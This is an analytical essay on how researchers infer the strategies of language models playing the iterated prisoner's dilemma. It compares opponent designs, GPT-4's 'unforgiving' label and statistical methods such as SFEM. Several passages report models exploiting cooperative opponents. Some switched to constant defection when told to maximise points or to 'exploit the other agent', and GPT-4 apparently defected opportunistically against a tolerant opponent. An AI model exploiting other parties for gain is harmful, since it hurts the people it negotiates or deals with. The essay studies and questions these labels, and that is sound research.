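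How well extortion works also depends on whether the opponent gives in. Press and Dyson compare the situation to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or reject it, leaving both worse off. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma (2015)* describes an earlier laboratory experiment in which people cooperated with extortionate strategies only half as often as with generous ones, and the generous strategies earned more. The paper suggests that the participants may have had too little opportunity to learn.

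### Partners and rivals

*Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018) sorts most of the well-known strategies into two classes. A *partner* cooperates fully with a copy of itself, and no opponent can earn more against it than that copy does. A *rival* never earns less than its opponent, whatever the opponent does. Extortioners and the strategy that always defects are rivals. Tit-for-tat, the grudger and win-stay lose-shift are partners if the game is likely to continue and cooperation is valuable enough.

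In an endless game without mistakes, where only the average payoff per round matters, a grudger is both. Consider what an opponent can do:

1. If the opponent never defects, both players earn 3 points in every round.
2. If the opponent defects, it gains 5 points on the grudger in that round. The grudger then defects for ever, so each later round is either level or puts the grudger 5 points ahead.

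The grudger is therefore never more than 5 points behind. In an endless game, the average gap per round shrinks to zero, so the grudger is a rival. It is also a partner, because two grudgers average 3 points each per round, while an opponent who defects can average at most 1 from then on.

This result needs more than an uncertain last round. Suppose the game has a 1 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts 100 rounds on average. An opponent who always defects still finishes 5 points ahead of the grudger, or about 0.05 points a round, so the grudger is not a rival. Hilbe and colleagues show that no strategy can be both a partner and a rival if the expected number of rounds is finite. No opening move suits both, because a partner must never be the first to defect and a rival must never be the first to cooperate.

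Mistakes cause a different conflict, between forgiving and punishing. Murase and Baek (2020) explain in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* that a partner has to forgive an accidental defection and a rival has to punish a deliberate one, but a player can't tell which it has seen. They searched for deterministic strategies that are still both partner and rival when mistakes are rare. They found none that remember one round, and only 8 among the 65,536 that remember two.

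Whether a strategy is a rival does not reliably indicate whether it takes advantage of its opponents. The table compares five strategies, using the Axelrod library's version of Prober.

| Strategy | Defects against always cooperate? | Tests first? | Extorts? | Rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | In every round | No | No | Yes |
| Prober | From round four on, after an opening defection | Yes | No | Only in an endless game |
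| Extortioner, k = 3 | In about 36 per cent of rounds | No | Yes | Yes, if it opens with defection |
| Grudger | Never | No | No | Only in an endless game |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Only after a mistake | No | No | No |

The grudger never harms a cooperator but can still be a rival. Win-stay lose-shift exploits a cooperator after a single accidental defection, even though it can be a partner.

### From defection to a disposition to exploit

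The usual argument about a model's character starts from the simplest of the four meanings of "exploitative". The model defects against an opponent who always cooperates, gaining points while the opponent loses them, even though it could have cooperated at no risk. The inference is that the model must be disposed to exploit, and would take advantage of others who can't or won't retaliate.

This argument assumes that the model defected for its own gain and would do the same if someone really stood to lose. Both assumptions are open to doubt in many experiments.

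Payne and Alloui-Cros prompted the model to maximise its total score. The best reply to an opponent that always cooperates is to defect in every round, so a model that follows the instruction competently will defect whether or not it would tend to exploit others without being told to maximise its score. A model that cooperates has either ignored the goal or failed to work out how its opponent plays. Defection is therefore weak evidence that a model is exploitative rather than obedient.

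In their basic prompt, Pal and colleagues told models that the final reward was the total number of points, but didn't tell them to pursue points. When they added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to always defect or a strategy very close to it. Claude had played Forgiver without that sentence. The payoffs were the same in both versions, so the change in Claude's play reflects the instruction rather than a fixed tendency to exploit.

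Obedience to the prompt doesn't fully explain the switch, however. The prompt did not say how the other player would behave, and always defecting scores poorly against an opponent who reciprocates. The three models may have taken the sentence as a request to compete, or applied the logic of a single round to a repeated game. Either mistake could occur without any intent to exploit the other player.

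The second assumption is doubtful because the opponent is often a short program with no use for points, so defecting does not harm it. Someone who plays ruthlessly against a chess program may still be considerate towards people. Hilbe and colleagues report that human participants who knew they were facing a program no longer seemed to care about fairness, and cooperated as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones.

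The experimenter knows that nobody can be harmed, but the model may represent the situation differently. Pal and colleagues' prompt mentions only "another agent", which could be a person or a program. A model that defects given this prompt may be treating the game as harmless, or it may be willing to defect against a person.

Defenders of the argument can reply that compliance is itself informative, because users will also ask these models to maximise things in practice, such as the profit from a negotiation. If one sentence can make a model abandon reciprocity, a user or a company could do the same, and the other party would be no better off because the model was following an instruction.

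Models also respond differently to the same instruction. When told to maximise their points, Llama 3.3 played like a grudger and GPT-5 followed a partly random version of win-stay lose-shift. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, every model received the same prompt, yet OpenAI's models stayed far more cooperative than Gemini. The prompt can't explain that difference, although some of it may come from unequal skill at maximising points.

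The reply does show that some models will defect against a cooperator when told to maximise their points in an abstract game. All five of Pal and colleagues' models also switched to always defecting when told to "exploit the other agent as much as possible". They were just as responsive when the added sentence asked them to maximise their points while keeping the other player's welfare in mind, and all five then played strategies close to Forgiver.

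To extend the claim to people, an experimenter would need to keep the instruction to maximise and change who bears the loss. One version of the prompt could describe the opponent as a program, and another as a person who will be paid according to their points. If a model defects against the program but cooperates with the person, its defections against the program show little about how it treats people. If it defects equally often against both, and the experimenter can establish that it understood the difference, that is much better evidence that it is willing to exploit someone when asked to maximise.

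## What each fixed opponent can reveal

A model can retaliate only if its opponent defects, and it can forgive only if the opponent defects and later cooperates. The choice of fixed opponents therefore limits which labels an experiment can support. Most experimenters choose from the same few opponents. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* uses always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and a random player, and Das and Dube include a grudger.

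The opponent can affect the model's moves only from round two onwards, because in round one the model has no history to read. Experimenters can pool opening moves from games against different opponents to get much better evidence about p0 than a single game provides. In Affonso's ten-round games, Claude Opus 4.6 always cooperated in the opening round, while GPT-5 Nano did so 2.4 per cent of the time.

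### The five usual opponents

*Always cooperate* shows whether a model defects without provocation. According to Affonso, the frontier Claude models cooperated with it in every round, earning 30 points a game out of a possible 50. This rules out *always defect* and any strategy that defects to test its opponent, but it is consistent with every nice strategy, however forgiving.

A model that defects against always cooperate in round one can't be responding to the opponent's tolerance, because it hasn't seen any yet, but a later defection might be a response to it. In one game that Das and Dube traced, the model's probability of defecting rose sharply only after its reasoning had settled on always cooperate as the opponent's type.

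*Always defect* shows whether a model's cooperation depends on getting any in return. An unconditional cooperator keeps cooperating and scores nothing. Tit-for-tat and the grudger both cooperate once and then defect, so telling them apart would take an opponent that cooperates again after defecting. Defection against *Always defect* is also weak evidence of motive, because it is the best reply whether a player is resentful, cautious or only maximising its score.

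Always defect is useful for detecting occasional generosity. A model that plays generous tit-for-tat cooperates after a defection with some probability q, here 0.1. In a ten-round game against always defect, it has nine such chances and cooperates on at least one of them in 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61 per cent, of games. Against an opponent that defects only once, it would look exactly like ordinary tit-for-tat in nine games out of ten.

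*Tit-for-tat* shows whether a model defects first and, if it does, how it responds to retaliation. Results against tit-for-tat separate reciprocating models from unconditional defectors, but not from unconditional cooperators, which cooperate with tit-for-tat just as often as reciprocators do. Affonso writes more broadly that the results separate reciprocating models, which cooperate at high rates, from models with a fixed strategy, but always cooperate is also a fixed strategy.

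The cooperation rate against tit-for-tat can also exaggerate a small difference. If a model plays tit-for-tat itself, one accidental defection in round two sets off a cycle of retaliation and cuts its cooperation rate over ten rounds from 100 to 50 per cent, even though its strategy has not changed.

A *grudger* cooperates until the model defects, then defects for the rest of the game. It shows whether a model avoids a defection it can never repair, and whether it keeps cooperating in vain after making one. It's also the opponent most sensitive to errors in the experiment. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, the program retries once if it can't read a model's answer, and records a defection if the retry also fails. An always-cooperate opponent would ignore that false defection and tit-for-tat would retaliate for it, but a grudger would defect for the rest of the game. Affonso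 instead excludes trials with unreadable answers.

If a model never defects first, it will play the same game against always cooperate, tit-for-tat and a grudger, with both players cooperating in every round. Using all three in effect repeats one test three times. The results may be good evidence that the model doesn't defect first, but they can't show how it responds to a defection.

A *random* opponent defects and returns to cooperation regardless of what the model does, so a long enough game can show how the model responds to each. The overall cooperation rate is a poor summary of such a game. Over ten rounds against a player that cooperates half the time, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift each cooperate 5.5 times on average, but tit-for-tat cooperates when the opponent cooperated in the previous round, while win-stay lose-shift cooperates when both players made the same move.

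Random play also gives a model no reason to cooperate, because the opponent's moves don't depend on the model's. Always defecting earns 3 points a round on average and always cooperating earns 1.5, so a model that correctly identifies the opponent and tries to maximise its points will defect every round, whatever the opponent does. Two models will also face different sequences of moves unless the experimenter draws the moves in advance and reuses them.

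Always cooperate and always defect make the same moves against every model. Affonso says this of fixed strategies in general, but tit-for-tat only applies the same rule to every model, and its moves depend on what the model did in the previous round.

A long list of opponents may also contain fewer distinct tests than opponents. Affonso's thirteen include tit-for-tat, suspicious tit-for-tat and "mirror", which all copy the model's last move from round two onwards. Reverse tit-for-tat and "anti-mirror" both play the opposite of that move. After the first round, the thirteen opponents follow ten different rules.

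### Which strategies leave the same record

An experimenter can avoid some of these problems by scripting the opponent's moves. The table gives the first five moves of five strategies against four scripts.

| Strategy | Against C,C,C,C,C | Against D,D,D,D,D | Against D,C,C,C,C | Against D,D,C,C,C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | CCCCC | CCCCC | CCCCC | CCCCC |
| Always defect | DDDDD | DDDDD | DDDDD | DDDDD |
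| Tit-for-tat | CCCCC | CDDDD | CDCCC | CDDCC |
| Grudger | CCCCC | CDDDD | CDDDD | CDDDD |
| Win-stay lose-shift | CCCCC | CDCDC | CDDDD | CDCCC |

Against an opponent that always cooperates, every strategy except always defect produces the same record of moves. An opponent that always defects separates win-stay lose-shift from the rest, but does not distinguish tit-for-tat from the grudger.

An opponent that defects once and then cooperates separates tit-for-tat from the grudger, but not the grudger from win-stay lose-shift. The last two both play C,D,D,D,D, but for different reasons. The grudger is still responding to the defection in round one. Win-stay lose-shift switches to defection after earning 0 in round one, and keeps defecting because it earns 5 in round two. An observer who sees only the moves could call either player unforgiving.

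A second defection separates all five. Win-stay lose-shift earns only 1 in round two, switches back to cooperation in round three, meets a cooperating opponent and stays there. So this strategy looks unforgiving after one defection and forgiving after two. More generally, if the opponent opens with a run of defections and then always cooperates, win-stay lose-shift ends up cooperating after an even number of defections and defecting after an odd number. A researcher who tests only one run length could mistake this for a fixed tendency to forgive or not.

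The D,C,C,C,C script also exposes a problem with the label "grudge-holder". Affonso gives this label to models that cooperate in more than 60 per cent of rounds after the opponent cooperates and in fewer than 3 per cent after the opponent defects. If the script continues with cooperation to round ten, a tit-for-tat player qualifies as a grudge-holder because it cooperates after all eight cooperative moves it can respond to and defects after the one defection. A real grudger defects after all nine moves, so Affonso's categories make it an unconditional defector.

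Affonso's figures pool many opponents, so a grudger facing mostly steady cooperators could also score above 60 per cent. The pooled rates do not isolate the rounds after an opponent has defected and then returned to cooperation, which are where a grudger and tit-for-tat behave differently.

### GPT-4 and the opponent that defects once

The best-known claim that a language model is unforgiving comes from Akata and colleagues, who extended the D,C,C,C,C script to ten rounds, so that the opponent defected in round one and cooperated afterwards. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4, text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002, Anthropic's Claude 2, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. The models played one another, copies of themselves and three programs: one that always cooperated, one that always defected, and the script.

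Mutual cooperation gave each player 8 points and mutual defection 5. A player who defected against a cooperator got 10, and the cooperator got 0. Mutual defection therefore earns a much larger share of the mutual-cooperation payoff than it does with the standard payoffs, so a player who holds a grudge loses proportionally less. The researchers stated in the prompt that there would be ten rounds and called the options J and F. They set the temperature to 0 and asked for a one-token answer, in effect a single letter.

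The table shows how often each model defected against the three programs, with the rates that four known strategies would produce.

| Player | Always cooperate | Always defect | Defects once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| text-davinci-003 | 90% | 40% | 10% |
| Claude 2 | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| text-davinci-002 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| *Grudger* | 0% | 90% | 90% |
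| *Tit-for-tat* | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| *Win-stay lose-shift* | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| *Always cooperate* | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4 cooperated in round one against the opponent that defects once, then defected in the other nine rounds. Akata and colleagues describe it as unforgiving and selfish. On this game alone, at least four explanations would fit:

- GPT-4 plays like a grudger and holds the first defection against its opponent.
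- GPT-4 plays win-stay lose-shift and repeats a defection that has just earned 10 points.
- GPT-4 reasons from the known end of the game. It cooperates at first in case the opponent reciprocates, then falls back on constant defection, which the researchers note is the equilibrium in a game of known length.
- GPT-4 has found an opponent that tolerates defection and is taking advantage of it.

The results against the other programs help narrow these down. Win-stay lose-shift would have defected in every other round against always defect, but GPT-4 defected in 90 per cent of rounds. Reasoning from the end also looks unlikely. GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds against always cooperate and against itself, whereas a player who took even the first step of backward induction would have defected in round ten. In further tests, Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 didn't change its play in the last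 round or when they varied the chance that the game would continue.

Taking advantage of the opponent is harder to rule out. The opponent cooperated in round three after GPT-4 defected in round two, so by round four the game history contained evidence that defection would go unpunished. Seven of GPT-4's nine defections came after that point, and each earned 10 points instead of 8. GPT-4 didn't exploit always cooperate, but it never defected against that program, so the history there contained no such evidence.

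One of the follow-up experiments supports this explanation. To test whether GPT-4 had failed to understand the opponent's pattern or had understood it but not acted on it, Akata and colleagues told the model that the opponent would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in all ten rounds, which earns the most points. Its first defection could not have been retaliation, because the opponent had not yet defected, but it could have been in anticipation of the announced defection.

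Akata and colleagues report in their 2023 preprint that, in another version, they told GPT-4 that the other player could make mistakes, and it started cooperating again in round three. Its moves were C, D, C and then further cooperation, which matches tit-for-tat. One added sentence changed the label, although the opponent made the same moves as before. This counts against a fixed refusal to forgive, but it doesn't exclude opportunism, because in round three GPT-4 had not yet seen whether its own defection would go unpunished.

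Akata and colleagues also checked whether the result depended on their wording. They shuffled the options, changed the letters, and expressed the payoffs as points, dollars or coins. Both players cooperated in at most 10 per cent of rounds in every combination but two, both of which used coins. The researchers then tried two cover stories, explicit goals, longer games and payoffs written out in words, and GPT-4 still tended not to forgive. The record of play was therefore fairly stable across prompts, but because the opponent stayed the same, these checks can't show which strategy produced it.

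The other models show why one opponent is not enough. Against the opponent that defects once, text-davinci-003 defected only once, and its score of 74 shows that it cooperated in round one and defected later. Tit-for-tat would produce the same defection rate and score, so an experimenter who used only this opponent could have concluded that the model reciprocates. But text-davinci-003 defected in 90 per cent of rounds against always cooperate, where tit-for-tat would never defect, and in only 40 per cent against always defect, where tit-for-tat would defect in 90 per cent.

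Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 cooperated in every round against every opponent, which fits the strategy "always cooperate". It may also fit a habit of answering J. The same researchers had the models play the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players prefer different activities but would both rather be together. J stood for the first player's preferred activity in that game, and these two models chose it every time as first player. In the preprint's prisoner's dilemma, J stood for cooperation. If the published runs kept that coding, a model that always answered J would produce both results. Relabelling the options could reveal this habit, but changing the opponent could not.

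Akata and colleagues also compare overall performance, dividing a model's points by the most it could have earned if both players had acted in its favour. GPT-4 scored highest of the five models on the prisoner's dilemma family, at 0.87. In the 10/8/5/0 game, uninterrupted mutual cooperation scores 0.8 and always defecting against a constant cooperator scores 1, so a high score doesn't mean a model is good at sustaining cooperation.

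The researchers also had 195 people play against GPT-4. When the model had to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, joint cooperation rose slightly, but the participants' average scores did not differ detectably. Unlike a fixed opponent, human partners vary in how they play, so two runs of the same model may face very different situations.

All five models are now old, with the davinci models dating from 2022 and the others from 2023. Newer models have played quite differently in games that Affonso adapted from the same prompts. Among OpenAI's models, average cooperation across ten games was 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini, 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano and 48.4 per cent for GPT-5.4. A label given to GPT-4 in 2023 therefore does not predict how its successors will play.

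Telling the model when the game will end has also become a more serious complication. GPT-4 apparently ignored the known end, but in Affonso's data GPT-4.1 cooperated in 47.1 per cent of ninth rounds and 1.5 per cent of tenth rounds. When a model like that defects late in a game of announced length, its defection may have nothing to do with an earlier defection by its opponent.

### More opponents, and opponents that change

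Singh and colleagues entered language models in a tournament with 240 classical strategies, rather than a handful of simple programs, using the standard payoffs. Games lasted either 50 announced rounds or an uncertain number, and each pair played 20 times with different random seeds. In the 50-round version, one model played 4,800 games, or 240,000 moves, against the whole collection. The prompt called the game an iterated prisoner's dilemma and the moves cooperate and defect, because this wording gave the most consistent play in a pilot study.

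The paper concludes that the models played at least as well as the best classical strategies, and were nice, provocable and generous. It doesn't name the models, so later researchers can't repeat the comparison or tell which generation of models it describes. It also gives no clear trait scores for them, and its table of traits lists thirteen classical strategies.

The traits themselves are hard to interpret:

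- *Niceness* draws on whether a player cooperates in the first round. Axelrod's definition is stricter, because it covers every round. The measure also appears to use "uncalled defections", which the paper does not define.
- *Retaliation*, the measure of provocability, is the share of the opponent's defections that the player answers with a defection. Always defect scores 100 per cent, the same as tit-for-tat, though nothing provoked it.
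- *Generosity* has no definition of its own in the paper.

Some of the printed scores also contradict the strategies' rules. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects after every defection by its opponent, yet the table lists it at 100 per cent for forgiveness and 0 for retaliation.

The tournament results are also somewhat at odds with generosity. Singh and colleagues report that the models' wins and score advantage both grew steadily during a game. With the standard payoffs, a growing average lead means that the models defected more often than their opponents. A nice player can do this by retaliating for longer than the opponent defected, as a grudger does, but it would be odd to call that generous. They conclude that models often favour "exploitative adjustments" over lasting mutual benefit.

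Having 240 opponents helps less with labelling than it might seem, because many of them are nice (they never defect first) and all of these cooperate throughout with a model that never defects first either. Averaging over all the opponents also hides which kind produced a response. Singh and colleagues do report that the models tended towards mutual cooperation with cooperative strategies, shifted to defection against those that mostly defected, and gained wins more slowly against strategies that adapted to them. This broad pattern rules out a single fixed move, but it fits tit-for-tat, a grudger and many other strategies.

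Singh and colleagues' experiments with a change of opponent are more promising. Halfway through a game, the program replaced one classical strategy with another without telling the model. A change from defection to cooperation works like the D,D,C,C,C script and can show whether a model accepts a return to cooperation. The paper lists four kinds of change, including this one, but its text describes the results of only two. When a cooperative opponent became a defecting one, the models' cooperation rate fell by about 20 per cent and then slowly recovered. When it became "competitive", mixing both moves, cooperation rose and fell by about 5 per cent before settling.

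Returning to cooperation only loses points against an opponent that now always defects, though Singh and colleagues treat this recovery as adaptation. Tit-for-tat would defect in every round after the first betrayal, so it would never recover on this measure. A slow return to cooperation could come from generosity, occasional attempts to restart cooperation, or a failure to notice that the opponent had changed.

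Ten people played under the same conditions. In the results table, the best model recovers 3.7 rounds after a switch, and people recover after 5.4. The abstract says that models rival or surpass human adaptability, but the introduction says that they adapt more slowly than people. The text also says that people cooperated more after the switch, but the table shows a cooperation rate of 62.3 per cent for people and 66.8 per cent for the model.

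In that table, the model cooperates in 81.4 per cent of rounds and averages 4.25 points. A player with that cooperation rate can average at most 3 × 0.814 + 5 × 0.186 = 3.37 points, even if the opponent always cooperates. Unless the two columns describe different rounds, at least one figure must be wrong. The mid-game switch is worth reusing, but these results are weak evidence about how quickly models adapt or how they compare with people.

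### Opponents that separate the labels

The opponents a test needs depend on which strategies it is meant to distinguish. An opponent that defects before the last round is enough to tell an unconditional cooperator from a conditional one. To tell tit-for-tat from the grudger, the opponent must defect and then return to cooperation. If the test also allows for win-stay lose-shift, it needs an opponent that opens with two defections, as in the D,D,C,C,C script.

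That script can't separate win-stay lose-shift from Forgiver, the strategy that Pal and colleagues found for Claude Sonnet 4. Both play C,D,C,C,C against it. But a slightly less regular script, in which the opponent plays D,C,D,D, gives seven strategies seven different records by round five:

| Strategy | First five moves |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | CCCCC |
| Always defect | DDDDD |
| Tit-for-tat | CDCDD |
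| Suspicious tit-for-tat | DDCDD |
| Grudger | CDDDD |
| Win-stay lose-shift | CDDCD |
| Forgiver | CDCDC |

The script works because the opponent returns to cooperation after one defection and later defects twice in a row. The opponent's move in round five doesn't matter, because the model chooses its own move before receiving it.

One game would still not be enough to tell these strategies apart. Tit-for-tat and Forgiver differ only in the fifth move, and a tit-for-tat player that defects by mistake in round three plays C,D,D,D,D, the same moves as a grudger. Strategies that involve chance, such as generous tit-for-tat, need repeated games in any case, and how many is a question for statistical labelling.

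A script also can't show whether a model defects out of resentment or opportunism, since the opponent's moves don't depend on the model's and defection always earns more. Telling the two apart requires an opponent that responds. Suspicious tit-for-tat is a good choice because it opens with a defection and then copies the model's previous move. With Akata and colleagues' payoffs, a model that cooperates in all ten rounds earns 72 points, while one that cooperates once and then always defects earns 50. A model that is playing to maximise its points and understands its opponent should therefore forgive the opening defection. If a model consistently gives up those 22 points by defecting, and can correctly describe how the opponent plays, "unforgiving" is a much better description of it than it was of GPT-4.

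Experimenters still need to test a model against both an opponent that always cooperates and one that retaliates before making any claim about exploitation, so that they catch strategies like the Axelrod library's Prober. They can keep the end of the game from confusing the results by leaving its length uncertain, or by announcing a long game and analysing only the early rounds.

No opponent can separate the two versions of the grudger if the model never makes a mistake, because both cooperate until the first defection and then always defect. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to write a history that the model would not have produced, as Pal and colleagues did in their two-round prompts.

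## Assigning a strategy label from recorded play

After a game, a researcher has to decide which strategy label fits the recorded moves. The three main methods are to count how many of the moves a known strategy would also have made, to estimate how common each strategy is across many records, and to train a classifier on simulated games and apply it to the real ones. Different methods can give the same record different labels.

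For example, suppose a model plays ten rounds against the script that Akata and colleagues used with GPT-4, which defects in round one and cooperates in the other nine. The model cooperates in round one, retaliates in round two, defects again in round three although the opponent has gone back to cooperating, and then cooperates in the last seven rounds.

### Counting matches

To label a model by counting matches, the researcher picks some candidate strategies, works out the move each would make in every round, and counts the rounds in which the model made the same move. The label is the candidate with the most matches.

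A researcher can work out a candidate strategy's moves in two ways. The first is to give the strategy the actual history before each round, including the model's own earlier moves, and see what it would do next. The second is to simulate a whole game in which the strategy plays the same opponent from round one, without using the model's moves.

Whether predictions use the actual history or a simulated game makes a large difference for win-stay lose-shift. The model earns 5 points in round two by defecting against a cooperator, so win-stay lose-shift correctly predicts another defection in round three. It also predicts defection in round four, but the model cooperates. If the prediction for round five uses the actual history, both players have just cooperated, so win-stay lose-shift predicts cooperation and is right for the rest of the game. In a simulated game, it keeps defecting through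 round ten and misses seven moves.

The table gives the misses for six strategies. The likelihood in the third column is the probability of the model's exact moves if each move has a 5 per cent chance of departing from the strategy.

| Strategy | Misses, actual history | Likelihood, actual history | Misses, simulated game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0.0315 | 1 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 0.0315 | 7 |
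| Grudger (memory-one) | 1 | 0.0315 | 7 |
| Always cooperate | 2 | 0.0017 | 2 |
| Grudger (whole game) | 7 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7 |
| Always defect | 8 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8 |

Tit-for-tat is the clear winner in the simulated games, while the actual history gives a three-way tie. Against a scripted opponent, the two calculations can differ only for strategies that depend on the player's own past moves. Tit-for-tat and the whole-game grudger depend only on the opponent's past moves, so their counts are the same in both.

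Using the actual history is closer to the definition of a strategy, which covers even histories that the strategy would not have produced itself. A simulation can also penalise a single departure many times. If the opponent responds to the player, the simulated opponent will soon make different moves from the real one, and the researcher will be comparing two different games. But using the actual history can also overstate how well a strategy fits. Win-stay lose-shift can't explain the model's return to cooperation in round four, which is its most notable move here, but this lowers the strategy's score by only one match.

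### Strategy frequency estimation

Unlike a count of misses, the strategy frequency estimation method (SFEM) indicates how much better one strategy fits than another. It does this by assuming that players follow their strategies with occasional errors. The economists Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced it for experiments with people in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011). Anwar and Georgalos (2026) apply it to both people and a language model in *Playing Against the Machine*.

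Suppose that a player following strategy k makes the prescribed move with probability 1 − γ and the opposite move with probability γ. If m of the n moves in a record match the strategy, the likelihood of the record is

P(record | k) = (1 − γ)^m × γ^(n − m).

In the example, tit-for-tat matches nine of the ten moves. With the error rate γ at 0.05, its likelihood is 0.95⁹ × 0.05, or 0.0315. A perfect match would have a likelihood of only 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, because a player who errs 5 per cent of the time often makes at least one error in ten rounds.

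Each additional miss divides the likelihood by 0.95/0.05, which is 19. Always cooperate has one more miss than tit-for-tat, so it is 19 times less likely to produce this record. If γ were 0.2, it would be only four times less likely, and a researcher could reasonably read the two defections as slips by an unconditional cooperator. Because the label depends on the assumed noise, SFEM usually estimates γ from the data.

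The next step is to combine the records. Let πₖ be the share of players who follow strategy k. The method looks for the shares and the value of γ that maximise

Σᵢ ln( Σₖ πₖ × P(record i | k) ),

where no share is negative and all the shares add up to 1. The inner sum is the probability of record i when nobody knows which strategy produced it. The outer sum adds up the logarithms of these probabilities over all the records.

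SFEM estimates the shares from all the records together, so other games can influence how the researcher reads an ambiguous one. Suppose the only candidates are tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift, with estimated shares of 80 and 20 per cent. The ten-round example fits both equally well, so the probability that it came from tit-for-tat is also 80 per cent. That preference comes entirely from the other games. If the example were the only record, every split between the two strategies would fit equally well, so SFEM could not determine their shares.

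In an experiment with people, each record usually belongs to a different person, and πₖ is the proportion of people who follow strategy k. It's less clear what πₖ means when every record comes from the same language model. An estimate of 60 per cent tit-for-tat and 40 per cent grudger might mean that the model picks one of the two at the start of each game. It might also mean that the model follows a single, partly random rule that isn't on the list, or that many of the games couldn't reveal which strategy it was following.

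Anwar and Georgalos's results for GPT-5.2 illustrate the problem. They had 180 people play seven games each against the model. After each round, there was an 80 per cent chance of another. Some participants could not chat with the model, some could chat before each game, and some could chat before every round. The table shows the estimated strategy shares for the model's own play, in per cent.

| | No chat | Chat before each game | Chat before every round |
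|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 90.3 | 47.3 | 64.2 |
| Grudger | 7.5 | 42.9 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 5.0 | 23.3 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 0 | 0 | 12.4 |
| Two-round punisher | 2.3 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rounds that follow a defection | 46.5 | 15.8 | 16.1 |

The grudger's share goes from 7.5 per cent to 42.9 per cent and then to zero. Anwar and Georgalos attribute this variation to the histories the model faced rather than to a change in its strategy, because people played very differently in the three conditions. The last row supports their explanation. Until someone defects, every strategy on the list except always defect prescribes cooperation, so only the rounds after a defection can distinguish the others. With chat, fewer than one round in six distinguished them.

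They also point out that GPT-5.2 nearly always opened with cooperation in all three conditions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because tit-for-tat, the grudger and always cooperate all open that way. The model also read the conversation before choosing, so the conversation could have changed how it responded to a defection, and the estimates can't rule this out.

Without chat, GPT-5.2 often punished a defection until the end of the game. A grudger would do this, but so would tit-for-tat if the partner kept defecting. Counting how long the punishments lasted can't account for the partner's moves, but SFEM can, because it compares each of the model's moves with what each strategy would have done given the partner's actual play.

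### The choice of candidates

The two-round punisher in that table cooperates until a defection, defects for two rounds and then cooperates again. In the ten-round example, it predicts C,D,D and then seven cooperations, exactly what the model played. Its likelihood is 0.60, 19 times that of tit-for-tat. The earlier tie arose only because the candidate list did not include a strategy that fitted better.

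SFEM has no option for "none of these". The shares have to add up to 100 per cent, so a player whose strategy isn't on the list counts towards whichever candidates come closest, and the misfit raises the noise estimate, γ. A high γ can therefore mean either that the players are erratic or that the list is missing a strategy they use.

Short records can't distinguish between all the known strategies, so adding every one to the candidate list isn't a good solution. An earlier experiment with people used 24 candidates, and Anwar and Georgalos cut these to six. They also tried lists that included random play and suspicious tit-for-tat, and kept the list that scored best on a criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. This is a sensible way to choose between lists, but the best-scoring list may still omit the true strategy.

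Simulations that test SFEM usually have the same limitation. *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game* (2023) reports a simulation of a different game, with 32 artificial players divided among four types. With little noise, the average estimates in one version were 18.9, 28.1, 37.2 and 15.8 per cent, compared with true shares of 18.8, 28.1, 37.5 and 15.6. The estimates were impressively close for such a small sample, but every artificial player followed a strategy on the list.

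Some researchers have identified strategies without a predefined list. *Data-Driven Dynamic Decision Models* (2016) describes a search through all strategies up to a certain complexity. Each strategy is written as a machine with a few internal states, and each state has its own move and rules for changing state. A machine fitted to 108,305 human decisions correctly predicted 82 per cent of another 27,083. Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Strategies from Observations in Long Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Experiments*, first grouped people by the outcomes they had experienced and how often they cooperated after each one. They then fitted a hidden Markov model to each group. In this model, a player moves between unobserved states, each with its own pattern of play, which allows for players who change strategy during a game.

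These methods can find a rule that nobody thought to include, but they produce a set of states and probabilities rather than a named strategy. Montero-Porras and colleagues still interpret their results by comparison with familiar strategies, describing what they found as "TFT-like" or "WSLS-like".

### Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 against random opponents

Fontana and colleagues introduced SFEM to the study of language models in a 2024 experiment on Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. Those models are now several generations old, so how they played is mainly of historical interest, but later researchers still cite the labels and the method.

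Fontana and colleagues had each model play games of 100 rounds with the standard payoffs against an opponent that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. They varied this probability from 0 to 1, and each model played 100 games at each value. The prompt gave the number of rounds, the ten most recent outcomes and the goal of earning as many points as possible in the long run. They also checked that the models could answer questions about the rules and the history of the game.

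They described the play in two ways. One was a set of five behavioural scores, which the table applies to the ten-round example.

| Score | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Nice | Whether the player avoids being the first to defect | Yes |
| Forgiving | Cooperating again after a defection; refusing an opponent's attempt to make peace lowers it | One refusal, then cooperation |
| Retaliatory | Share of unprovoked defections answered at once with a defection | 1 of 1 |
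| Troublemaking | Share of the opponent's cooperative moves answered with a defection | 1 of 8 |
| Emulative | Share of moves that copy the opponent's last move | 8 of 9 |

These scores don't force a choice between tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift, but their names can mislead. Once its opponent has defected, a grudger answers every later cooperation with a defection, so it gets a very high troublemaking score even though it never defects first. The niceness score depends heavily on the opponent. An opponent that cooperates only 10 per cent of the time opens with a defection in nine games out of ten, and in those games a model counts as nice if it cooperates in round one.

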